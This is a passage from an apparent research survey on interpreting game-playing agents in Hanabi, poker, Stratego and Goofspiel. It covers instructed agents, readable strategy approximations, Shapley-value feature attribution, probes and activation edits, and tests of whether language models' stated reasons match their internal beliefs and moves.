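Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the points that will follow from action a, and λ sets the influence of the language model. An approved action gains λβ over one that is not approved. Suppose λβ is 0.2, and the language model approves of a colour hint but not a rank hint. If the agent expects 15.0 points after the rank hint and 14.9 after the colour hint, it gives the colour hint. If it expects only 14.5 after the colour hint, it gives the rank hint. The instruction can therefore determine which of several about equally good conventions the agent follows, but it has less effect when following it would lose more points.

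Hu and Sadigh reduced λ as training went on. They also collected all the language model's answers beforehand, so the model is not used during the games. It could not have played well by itself, because the only information it received about the position was the partner's last action.

In a smaller game, the instruction specified part of the strategy and the agents learned the rest in training. Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point, but Bob can't. She says a number to him, and he picks a ball or ends the game. Ordinary training produced arbitrary codes. With an instruction for Bob to select the number Alice said, all ten runs produced the natural convention. Bob also learned, without being instructed to, to end the game when Alice repeated a number.

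In Hanabi, the instructed agents scored between 23.78 and 24.25 in self-play, at most 0.18 points below agents trained the same way without an instruction. They also gave far more hints of the type named in their instruction.

Ten people then played one game with each of three partners: an agent trained without an instruction, an instructed agent whose instruction they had not read, and an instructed agent whose instruction they had read. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

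| Partner | Average score (± standard error) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding lost games. Counting only the games in which the team kept at least one life, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. A person who did not know the convention could play nearly as well when the team survived, but the team often lost all its lives.

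The test was small, but the difference between hiding and showing the instruction is large compared with the errors. Training the agent to follow an instruction did not help people who hadn't read it. Hu and Sadigh did not test whether a written description of the ordinary agent's habits would have helped as much. That agent mixes colour and rank hints, so its habits would probably be harder to describe.

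### Readable agents and readable approximations

Cyclone and the ordered list are readable agents because the weights or rules that people read also determine the moves. The hold'em trees are also readable agents, although they began as copies of a solved strategy. If the designers had used the stored table to play and published the trees to explain it, the trees would have been a readable approximation.

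The usual check on an approximation is how often it makes the same move as the original. This can be misleading because it ignores how much each difference costs. Suppose two trees imitate a poker network over 1,000 decisions. Tree A differs from the network only ten times, but each time it calls a huge bet that the network folds to, and it loses 50 big blinds on average, or 500 in total. Tree B differs 100 times but loses a tenth of a big blind each time, or 10 in total.

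| | Moves that match | Total loss | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 99% | 500 big blinds | 0.5 big blinds |
| Tree B | 90% | 10 big blinds | 0.01 big blinds |

Tree A matches more moves but loses 50 times as much. It would also mislead anyone who wanted to know how the network responds to huge bets.

Bluffs cause the same problem. In the Kuhn poker strategy with *a* = 1/3, the rule "bet the king and check everything else" matches eight of nine opening moves on average. It misses only the bluffs with the jack, but an opponent who notices their absence can double the first player's average loss. Designers should therefore report how much an approximation's mistakes worsen results, including against an opponent who adapts to them.

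*PokerSkill* gives a language model readable rules written by poker experts. The rules cover about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand, with 46 thresholds for bet sizes. A program selects the rules that fit the situation and narrows the options, and the model picks one. With this help, three models lost between 57 and 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand to GTO Wizard, compared with 132 to 204 without it. The rules can't fully explain a move when they leave the model more than one option. *PokerSkill* reports that the rules alone do not make a strong strategy.

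Language models can also write the readable agent itself. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses them to generate policies in the form of code.

### Strength, length and coverage

| Approach | Playing strength | Length | Unusual situations | What chooses the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from ten-card poker | Not measured for the rules alone | One sentence each | No advice on bluffs | The person |
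| Hold'em trees | Beat Slumbot, but lose to the strategy they copy | Up to 15 questions per decision | Cover every hand, but not the order of bets | The trees |
| Ordered Hanabi rules | Varies widely between agents | A short list | The last rule covers them, perhaps badly | The rules |
| Cyclone | 16.5 points with people | 12 weights | Weighs immediate effects only | The weights |
| Instructed Hanabi agents | 18.7 points with people who know the instruction | About two sentences | The instruction may not apply | A neural network |

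The two Hanabi scores come from different groups of people, so they do not show which agent is the better partner.

The instructed agents can play well and still have a short description because it covers so little of what they do. A partner can learn from it how to read a colour hint, but not why the agent discarded one card instead of another. The ordered rules and Cyclone's weights can explain any move, though a person would struggle to calculate Cyclone's probabilities during a game. In poker, some rules are short enough to memorise, but they leave many decisions open. The trees that cover every decision are too long to learn.

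### Whether publishing a strategy weakens it

An opponent can exploit a simple strategy by learning to predict it, and publishing the strategy removes the need to learn it through play. In a two-player game with opposed goals, publishing an equilibrium strategy doesn't weaken its guarantee, which holds even against an opponent who has read it. In Kuhn poker, the first player could show the opponent the full table of betting probabilities and still lose no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The player has to hide only their card and, until they act, the result of each random choice.

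The short poker rules do not have this protection, because they are not equilibrium strategies. The best possible opponent, knowing the five-level trees, could exploit them for $0.09 to $0.21 per hand. Keeping the trees secret would help only until an opponent had seen enough hands to work out the pattern. The hold'em trees were tested against Slumbot and their designers' own programs, none of which was meant to exploit them, so it is unknown how much an opponent would gain if they were published.

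With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee, so publishing it could hurt the player who uses it. In Hanabi, the reader is a partner who shares the score, and publishing a strategy can help only if the partner understands it and uses it well.

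## Finding which information a trained player uses

Researchers can study which information affects a trained player's moves even when nobody can turn the player into readable rules. They can hide part of what the player sees and check how its moves change, or examine the numbers its network computes when choosing a move.

### The Shapley value

Hiding one piece of information at a time gives misleading results when several pieces work together. Suppose an agent holds the ace of hearts and there are three hearts on the table. Its chance of betting depends on what it can see:

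| Visible to the agent | Chance of betting |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| The ace only | 30% |
| The three hearts only | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

Hiding the ace lowers the chance by 60 percentage points, and hiding the three hearts lowers it by 50. These drops add up to 110 points, but the two pieces of information together raise the chance by only 60.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings, solves this problem by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. The ace contributes 10 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 35. The three hearts contribute 0 if they come first and 50 if they come second, so their value is 25, and the two values add up to the full 60 points.

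For m features, the Shapley value of feature j is:

φ(j) = sum over S of [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here S stands for each set of features without j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With two features, it is always 1/2.

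Fujii, who applied the Shapley value to games of imperfect information, notes that it is the only way to divide the output among the features that satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the actual output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if its effect on the output stays the same or grows in every combination. But the values do not show how the features interact. In the example, a reader cannot tell from the values 35 and 25 that 50 of the 60 points arise only when the ace and the three hearts appear together.

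### How much a feature is worth in a game

One of Fujii's two methods measures how much a feature helps someone who plays as well as possible with the information available. Fujii tested it on Goofspiel, a game in which two players each hold cards numbered from 1 to k. The prizes come from a shuffled deck of the same cards. In each round, the players see one prize card and each secretly choose a card from their hand. Whoever plays the higher card scores the prize card's number in points, and nobody scores if they tie. The player with more points at the end wins.

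To withhold a feature, Fujii merges all the information sets that differ only in that feature, so the player must choose each action with the same probability in all of them. Fujii then solves the new game with a version of counterfactual regret minimisation and uses the player's average result as v(S). The opponent keeps the full view, because if it lost information too, a more detailed view for the player would no longer guarantee an equilibrium strategy that is harder to exploit.

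With five cards per player, the values were:

| Feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Current prize card | 0.298 |
| Prize cards still in the deck | 0.295 |
| Difference in points | 0.101 |
| Opponent's remaining cards | 0.096 |

These values fit the intuitive strategy of playing high cards for high prizes and saving them while high prizes remain in the deck. Simpler tests that hid one feature and left the other three visible would have missed this pattern, because the result was about the same whichever feature Fujii hid.

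The solutions are approximate, so the small gap between the last two values means little. With all four features visible, the player even finished slightly ahead of the opponent. Fujii attributes this to redundant details in the opponent's fuller view that slowed its learning.

### What a particular player responds to

Fujii's other method explains one decision by a finished player, whose strategy stays fixed. Withholding a feature here means replacing its value with one from another position. The method has five steps:

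1. Average the player's move probabilities over random positions with the same legal moves. This is the starting point.
2. Draw another such position at random, and put the features in a random order.
3. Find a position in which the feature under study and all the features before it have their actual values, while the others have values from the random position.
4. Replace the feature under study as well, and record how much the move probabilities change.
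5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the changes.

When a combination of features never occurs in the game, Fujii uses the average from step 1, so part of a feature's value may come from this substitute instead of the player's behaviour.

In one four-card game, the player has a 1 and a 4 left, and the opponent has a 3 and a 4. The current prize is 3, the last prize will be 4, and the player leads by three points. The strategy plays the 1 with probability 67.0%, which the method explains like this:

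| | Chance of playing the 1 |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 49.5% |
| Current prize | +5.4 points |
| Prize left in the deck | +4.5 points |
| Difference in points | +4.2 points |
| Opponent's cards | +3.8 points |

The rows add up to 67.4%, presumably because the method is approximate. All four features count as modest reasons to play the 1.

This position is small enough to solve by hand. Each player has only one card left after this round, so the two choices decide the game:

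| | Opponent plays the 3 | Opponent plays the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays the 1 | Draw | Player wins |
| Player plays the 4 | Player wins | Opponent wins |

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, playing the 1 two-thirds of the time gives the player an average of 1/3 whichever card the opponent chooses. At any other rate, the opponent could choose a card that lowers that average. This explanation of the 67% depends on the outcomes, which are not in the list of features. The Shapley values accurately describe what the strategy responds to, but they do not explain why two-thirds is the right frequency.

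### The cost of the calculation

A set of m features has 2^m subsets, and a separate version of the game must be solved for each one. With four features, Fujii had to solve 16 versions of Goofspiel, using ten million steps for each. Ten features would require 1,024 versions. The blueprint for Pluribus took eight days to calculate, so 16 calculations of that size would take 128 days.

Explaining a finished player takes less computation because it doesn't require solving the game again. Fujii used a million samples, each comparing two positions, so every feature takes about two million look-ups in the stored strategy. If the player were a neural network, the program would have to run the network in place of each look-up.

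Fujii tested both methods only on Goofspiel, where every feature in the study is public. Neither experiment shows whether a player has formed a belief about hidden cards.

### Hiding earlier hands from a poker agent

A poker experiment shows why it matters whether a player has learned to play without the information hidden from it. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* receives a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent, which it can use to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Its designers hid this record from the trained agent in Kuhn poker and in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. The table gives the agent's average winnings against weak opponents, in big blinds per hand.

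| Game and opponents | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The agent clearly uses the record, but the drop in performance when the record is hidden may not equal the record's value, because the agent had not trained to play without it. The designers treat the drop as a lower bound on that value. This is doubtful, because they also found that the agent without its record did no better than a simpler agent that had never had a record or trained against weak opponents. Hiding the record may therefore have disrupted the main agent's play in other ways.

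A fairer comparison is with an agent trained against the same opponents but without any record. The designers trained one, and in Leduc the main agent won more than the agent without a record.

### Probes

A network processes information in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers leave the network unchanged and train a separate small model, called a probe, to predict a chosen quantity, such as an opponent's card, from these activations.

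A linear probe gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w_n h_n + b

Each h is an activation, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. A nonlinear probe first combines the activations into intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero, and then combines the rest into scores.

A nonlinear probe can do more computation of its own than a linear one. Suppose the activations encode only the identities of a player's two cards. No linear probe can reliably tell from them whether the cards form a pair, because that depends on how the two identities combine. A nonlinear probe can learn to compare the cards, so it could detect pairs even if the network never did.

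### What the Othello experiments established

Much of the current method comes from research on Othello, a board game without hidden information in which players place black and white discs and flip the ones they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

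They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. At the network's seventh layer, a nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network with the same design. The difference came from what the network had learned in training.

Linear probes had a high error of 22.2% at the same layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced this to the choice of target. A linear probe was right 99.5% of the time when it predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later reported that seven language models trained on Othello had also learned the layout of the board.

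To find out whether the network used this information, Nanda and colleagues changed it. If d is the direction in the activations that the probe associates with "mine", this edit makes an opponent's disc look like the player's own:

new activations = old activations + α × d

The number α sets the size of the edit. If the network uses the decoded board to choose moves, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board after the edit. Measured against those moves, its predictions contained 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it.

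*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the Othello work to separate two claims: that information is present in a network, which probes mainly support, and that the network's behaviour depends on that information, which edits mainly support. Even a successful edit may leave part of the behaviour unexplained. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished working out the board state, so it may also have had a simpler way to find them.

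### Emergent World Beliefs

*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach to poker. The team trained a language model the size of GPT-2, with 87 million parameters, on more than two million synthetic hands of six-player no-limit hold'em. The simulated players differed in how often they bluffed, raised and called. The team hid some entries in the written record of each hand and trained the model to restore them. The result is more a model of poker records than a trained player, because it did not learn by trying to win.

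The team then probed for hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, and for equity, the estimated chance of winning. A linear probe identified hand rank correctly about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. A nonlinear probe's equity predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the values calculated by simulation, accounting for about 35% of the variation in equity. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the model has developed an internal representation of poker hands and of its own uncertainty.

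The hand-rank result is weak evidence for a belief because hand rank involves no uncertainty about the opponents. It follows from the player's two cards and the shared cards, all of which are in the record. Given the gap between 80% and 98%, it is also unclear how much of the calculation the nonlinear probe did itself.

Equity seems closer to a belief because it depends on hidden cards, but much of it can be calculated from the visible ones. For example, a pair of kings is a strong favourite against a random hand before anyone has bet. To show that the model infers something from betting, the probe would have to predict equity better than a calculation that ignores the bets.

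Both targets were easiest to decode from the early layers. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what the model needs to predict the next entry. Alternatively, the early layers may still contain a fairly direct copy of the cards, from which the probes can calculate the answers. Kamel and colleagues do not report probing an untrained network, which would help to decide between these explanations because even random layers preserve some of their input.

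Its appendix argues that a model predicting poker records should maintain a belief about the hidden hands, and that its predictions should be linear in that belief. For example, if a Kuhn poker player with a queen thinks the opponent has a 25% chance of holding the jack and a 75% chance of holding the king, the player's chance of winning a showdown is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0, or 25%. This shows how an ideal model would use a belief, but not that the trained model has one. The appendix also lists editing decoded beliefs as part of the research programme, but the paper reports no results from such edits.

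### A target that depends on past actions

Kuhn poker offers a cleaner target. Suppose the agent has the queen and the opponent, who acts first, uses the equilibrium strategy that always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three. The agent's chance of having the better card depends on whether the calculation takes the opponent's action into account:

| Opponent's action | Ignoring the action | Using the action |
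|---|---|---|
| Bet | 50% | 25% |
| Check | 50% | 100% |

The agent's card is the same in both rows, so if a probe outputs values near 25% and 100%, the activations contain evidence about the opponent's action as well as the card. A control with an untrained network is still necessary, because a nonlinear probe could combine the card and the action by itself.

For Hanabi, Foerster and colleagues compare two beliefs, one based only on literal information and one that also takes into account the partner's choice of action. A probe for inference should predict the difference between them. For instance, if "red" early in a game usually means "red 1", the agent should think the card is much more likely to be a 1 than the roughly 30% that the literal hint supports.

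The closest published experiment on a trained player comes from Indian Rummy. Two players each hold 13 cards and try to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the visible top card of the discard pile or an unseen card from the deck, then discards one. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network that won 53.9% of its games against the strongest earlier program.

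Mohan then used a linear probe to predict the opponent's hand. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's cards, or about six of 13. Card counting, which treated all unseen cards as equally likely, found 37.3%, or about five. Mohan suggests the network had learned from the cards the opponent picked up and discarded.

The target is better than hand rank because the opponent's cards are hidden, but the card-counting baseline is too easy to beat. The network's input lists the cards the opponent has taken from the discard pile. Such a card must still be in the opponent's hand unless they have since discarded it, yet the baseline gives it the same probability as any other unseen card. The probe could therefore beat the baseline by recovering that list, without any inference about the remaining cards. A fairer baseline would give the known cards a probability of 100%.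 The study has no untrained-network control and does not edit the activations.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies linear probes to a language model playing an extended form of Kuhn poker. The probes' targets include opponents' private cards.

### Testing whether the player uses the belief

Even when a probe accurately decodes a well-chosen target, that information may have no effect on play. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, studied agents for games without hidden information and found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe could decode a concept and how important the concept was to the agent.

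Researchers can test whether a belief affects an agent's play by editing the activations that represent it. In the Kuhn poker example, an agent with the queen that faces a bet has a 25% chance of winning if it calls, and calling and folding are equally good. Suppose researchers find the direction in its activations that represents the chance that the opponent has the jack. If they use it to raise that chance to 50%, calling is worth 0 chips on average and folding still loses one, so the agent should call more often. If they lower it to 10%, calling loses 1.6 chips on average, so the agent should fold more often.

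Researchers can check the edit by testing the agent with other cards. It should still call every bet with a king and fold with a jack. If the edit changes those decisions too, it may have disrupted the network instead of changing one belief. Researchers should also try edits of the same size in random directions, which should have less effect.

The edit might change nothing, because the agent could have learned to call with the queen one time in three without using an estimate of the opponent's card. The probe would then have found real information that this decision did not depend on.

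*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) uses similar edits to change how an agent behaves. It trains probes on the agent's activations, then uses a person's observations to update what the agent represents. In a card game, a person who knew that the opponent never bluffed could use this method to correct the agent, as long as the agent's decisions depended on the edited information.

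A single changed move may also affect the rest of the game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that players respond to an altered action, so researchers have to let later moves change too. It removes a decoded direction from the activations and lets the interaction continue. In Hanabi, an edit that makes an agent give a different hint could look harmless on that turn but lead the team to lose a life on the next.

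### Tools for several interacting agents

Poupart and colleagues recommend applying these and other methods directly to trained multi-agent systems. They report no experiments of their own, but most of the tools they discuss suit games with hidden information:

| Tool | How it works | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations | Raise a poker agent's estimate that the opponent is bluffing |
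| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Find where a Hanabi agent stores the meaning of a hint |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites activations as a few active features at a time | Look for beliefs that nobody thought to probe for |
| Circuit discovery | Searches for the parts of a network that a behaviour needs | Separate the parts that read hints from those that choose them |

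To use activation patching, researchers could give a Hanabi agent two positions that differ only in whether its partner said "red" or "blue". If copying one layer's activations from the "red" position into the "blue" one makes the agent play its newest card, that layer carries the information that led to the play.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a target in advance, but they still have to work out what its features mean. A feature that is active whenever an opponent raises might represent that the opponent has a strong range, or only that they raised.

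Poupart and colleagues also suggest comparing agents' internal representations to find messages with similar meanings. Two Hanabi agents could use different colour hints to mean "play your newest card" but have similar activations when they receive those hints. The comparison could help researchers translate between private codes that look unrelated in play.

### Strong agents in the three games

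Apparently, no published study has both probed a strong Hanabi, poker or Stratego agent for a belief and edited that belief to test its effect on play. Existing accounts of these agents rely mostly on their moves. *Expected Return Symmetries* has an appendix on interpreting Hanabi agents, but it examines how consistently a rank hint leads the partner to play the fifth card, not what happens inside the network. Sokota and colleagues use belief networks for Hanabi and Stratego, but these are separate from the networks that choose moves.

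Perolat and colleagues also identify DeepNash's bluffs from positions on the board. In one game, DeepNash's moves made its hidden 10 look like a weaker piece. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. Perolat and colleagues call this a negative bluff because the piece was stronger than it seemed. The moves fit that description, but DeepNash could have made them without estimating what the opponent would think.

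To test whether a Stratego agent estimates what an observer believes about its hidden pieces, researchers could train a probe to predict the probability an observer would assign to one of those pieces being the 10. Ataraxos already receives a rough version of this probability as input, calculated as if its pieces moved at random, so decoding that number would show only that the network had kept it. A better target would be the prediction of an observer who has learned from Ataraxos's games. If a probe could decode that prediction, researchers could edit the agent's estimate as if the piece had already been exposed as the 10, and see whether the agent stopped using that piece as bait.

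## Whether language models' stated reasons match their beliefs and moves

Researchers have to probe a poker or Hanabi network's activations to find out what it has inferred about the hidden cards. With a language model, they can also ask what it has inferred. The model can choose a move and explain it in the same reply, but the explanation may have little to do with how it chose the move.

Suppose a language model holds a middling card in a poker game, faces a large bet and folds. It writes that it folded because the bet suggests a high card. This explanation depends on three links, and any of them could be broken:

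- **From observation to belief:** the model may not have used the size of the bet to estimate the opponent's card.
- **From belief to action:** the model may have estimated the card well but folded for another reason, such as a habit of folding middling cards.
- **From belief or action to statement:** the written reason may describe a belief the model does not hold, or one that had no effect on the fold.

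The fold may be correct and the reason may be sound poker advice even if all three links are broken.

### From observations to belief

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examines the first two links in three models whose activations anyone can inspect: Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, and Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B from 2025. They played three games:

- In a repeated game, two players each choose action A or B. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds.
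- In an extended version of Kuhn poker, three language models play each other with 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who does not know it.

The team measured each belief in two ways. A linear probe predicted the hidden fact from the model's activations just before the model chose an action. Separately, they gave the model the same game record and asked it about the fact directly, for example which card Player 0 was most likely to have.

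The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts tested, including the opponent's card in poker. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the team compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe.

The comparison favours the probes, so it does not show that the models knew more than they said. The poker probe learned from about 1,300 examples labelled with the true cards, so it could learn how these particular players bet with each card. The models had no such examples when they answered the question.

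The team trained linear models directly on the payoffs and past actions to test whether the probes were doing the inference themselves. The linear models did almost as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, because that estimate is close to a simple count of past actions. They did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or identifying which of two types of opponent the language model faced, while the probes did much better. So the activations contained some results that the language models had worked out. But the team ran this check only on the repeated games, so part of the gap in poker may come from the probe's training.

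The beliefs were also less accurate when forming them took several steps. With the larger models, probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when each type had one stated strategy, but less than 65% of the time when the strategy also depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue".

The team then checked how the beliefs changed as new evidence arrived. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. A player who started at 50% should therefore move to 69%. In general:

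change in log odds = log [P(action | second type) / P(action | first type)]

Early in the repeated games, the changes in the decoded beliefs followed this rule fairly closely. Their correlation with the correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In the repeated games, Llama's later changes were mostly in the right direction but too small. Late in a game, a model's internal estimate may barely move even when the model writes that the latest action changed its mind.

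### From belief to action

Suppose the model earns these points in one round:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the model estimates that the opponent plays A 63% of the time, playing A is worth 5.7 points on average and playing B is worth 6.9, so it should play B.

The team made this calculation for 1,000 repeated games, using the belief decoded from each model's activations. Choosing the best action for that belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal results. The pattern was the same for beliefs the models stated in words, so the models often played worse than they would have by acting on those stated beliefs. This result does not cover poker, where the best action is much harder to calculate.

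The letter used to label an action also affected Llama's choice. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". Changing the order of the labels showed that Llama favoured the letter rather than whichever action came first. A stated reason that mentioned only the opponent's habits would leave out this influence.

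The team also edited the models' activations, using the direction found by the probe. In the repeated games, the edits moved a model's play towards how it would play against the chosen opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the edits were meant to make an opponent's card seem higher to the model, but for gpt-oss 20B they worked no better than chance. Either the models make little use of these beliefs, or the probe's direction captures only part of what they use.

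Models can also choose well without the belief that would seem to explain the choice. The probes were least accurate in the hardest version of the opponent-type test, where the models had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The team suggests that the models responded directly to the past actions and payoffs. Llama could therefore have made a good move and explained it by correctly naming the opponent's type, even if the type had played no part in the decision.

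### Models that reason in writing

In these experiments, the models had to reply with only an action. They stated their beliefs in answer to a separate question, so the statements could not affect the moves. When the team added the decoded beliefs to the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their results did not consistently improve.

The team also tested newer models through their providers' services. GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, could reason in writing before answering. Their stated beliefs were more accurate in almost every test, and most of the preference for particular letters disappeared. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, answered without reasoning in writing first. Acting on its own stated belief would have earned it more in only 8.5% of cases in games with two actions, but in 28.1% of cases in games with three.

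Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its beliefs about the opponent before choosing its moves, so those statements could have influenced them. The team read the reasoning but did not edit it to see whether the moves would change. The team also had no access to these models' activations, so could not check whether the statements matched their internal beliefs.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that tests of theory of mind often combine. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another player will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to that player. They measure the second by regret:

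regret = sum over all rounds of (reward for the best response − reward actually received)

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have an average regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
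|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but still played about as badly as a random player. Llama 2 is an old model, and GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest that the gap between predicting the opponent and playing well has narrowed in very simple games.

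A Hanabi example can use the hint "dialects" that Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) define in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. In dialect A, a colour hint means "play the newest hinted card", and a rank hint means "keep the hinted cards". Dialect B reverses the two meanings.

Suppose a partner uses dialect A and holds one red card, a 4, while the red stack has reached only 1. A model that predicts its partner will play the 4 if given the hint "red" has good literal theory of mind. To show functional theory of mind as well, it has to avoid that hint, and could name the rank instead so that the partner keeps the card. If it hints "red" despite predicting correctly, the team loses a life. An agent that always gives rank hints would avoid the mistake without predicting anything, so one good hint is weak evidence of either ability.

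### Comparing explanations of Hanabi hints

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, asked language models to explain their hints during five-player games. Each hint produced three statements:

1. The player giving the hint writes the reason for it.
2. The same player predicts how the receiver will interpret it.
3. The receiver writes what they think the hint was meant to achieve.

After the game, another language model scores how well these statements agree. The first-order score compares the receiver's interpretation with the reason for the hint. The second-order score compares the predicted interpretation with the actual one.

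Liang and colleagues tested 14 models in 30 to 50 games each. The table shows five of these models. The game scores are converted from a 100-point scale to Hanabi's usual 25 points.

| Model | Game score | First-order score (of 100) | Second-order score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
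| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 62.0 | 20.7 |

Across the 14 models, game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's hint matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret one. With only 14 models, however, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.38 to 0.92 and 0.07 to 0.85, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

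Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 30B are also exceptions to the overall pattern. Llama 3.3 did much better on both measures of theory of mind, but Qwen3 scored more than twice as many points. Perhaps Llama 3.3 interpreted the hints correctly but failed to act on them, or perhaps the statements did not reflect how either model chose its moves.

The scores cannot show whether a model's stated reasons match its beliefs and moves, because they compare statements only with other statements. Liang and colleagues treat the written reason as the true purpose of the hint. If a model gave the hint for another reason, a receiver that agreed with the false explanation would still earn a high score. A more capable model may also write better explanations and play better without one causing the other. Researchers could test for a causal link by replacing the receiver's written interpretation with a different one before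 the receiver moves, then checking whether the move changes.

### Giving a model a belief graph

Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, did change what models read before they moved. They gave them a belief graph, a structured record of what each player knows about the cards and what players think the others know. They tested it in six Hanabi positions:

| What the position tests | Best action |
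|---|---|
| Avoiding a redundant hint | Give a rank hint |
| Saving a critical card | Give the hint that saves it |
| Trusting a partner's hint | Play the hinted card |
| Learning from a hint nobody gave | Discard the unhinted card |
| Recognising a finesse | Wait |
| Updating beliefs after a move | Play the card that has become playable |

The graph had a clear effect only in the finesse. In this position, Alice has pointed to the player's green card, which looks like an instruction to play it. The green stack has reached 1, but the card is apparently a 3, so the player must hold it until someone plays the green 2.

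The team either gave the models the graph as text in the prompt or had a program use it to produce a ranked shortlist of three actions. The models had to choose from the shortlist in one version and could ignore it in another. The table shows how often each model made the right choice in the finesse.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | About 20% | 10% | 60% |
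| Correct graph as text | About 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Must use the shortlist | 100% | – | 100% |
| May ignore the shortlist | 95% | 100% | 10% |

Most of these samples contain 10 or 20 trials. The first three figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash probably come from about five trials each, if the team divided its trials equally among the positions.

The correct graph clearly helped Flash Lite, but it may not have helped the model reason about other players. The text included an instruction not to play card 3, and the shortlist ranked waiting first, so a model could succeed just by following them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that a random shortlist led to no correct answers in the finesse, but randomizing the shortlist also removes the recommendation to wait. A better control would include the instruction without the graph.

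The experiments with false belief graphs allow a direct check on a stated reason. When the graph wrongly marked the green card as playable, Flash Lite replied, "According to the belief graph, green is playable. I will play green." It made the right choice in only about 4% of these trials, but it was right in only 10% of trials with no graph. It would probably have played the card without the graph, even though its reply gave the graph as the reason.

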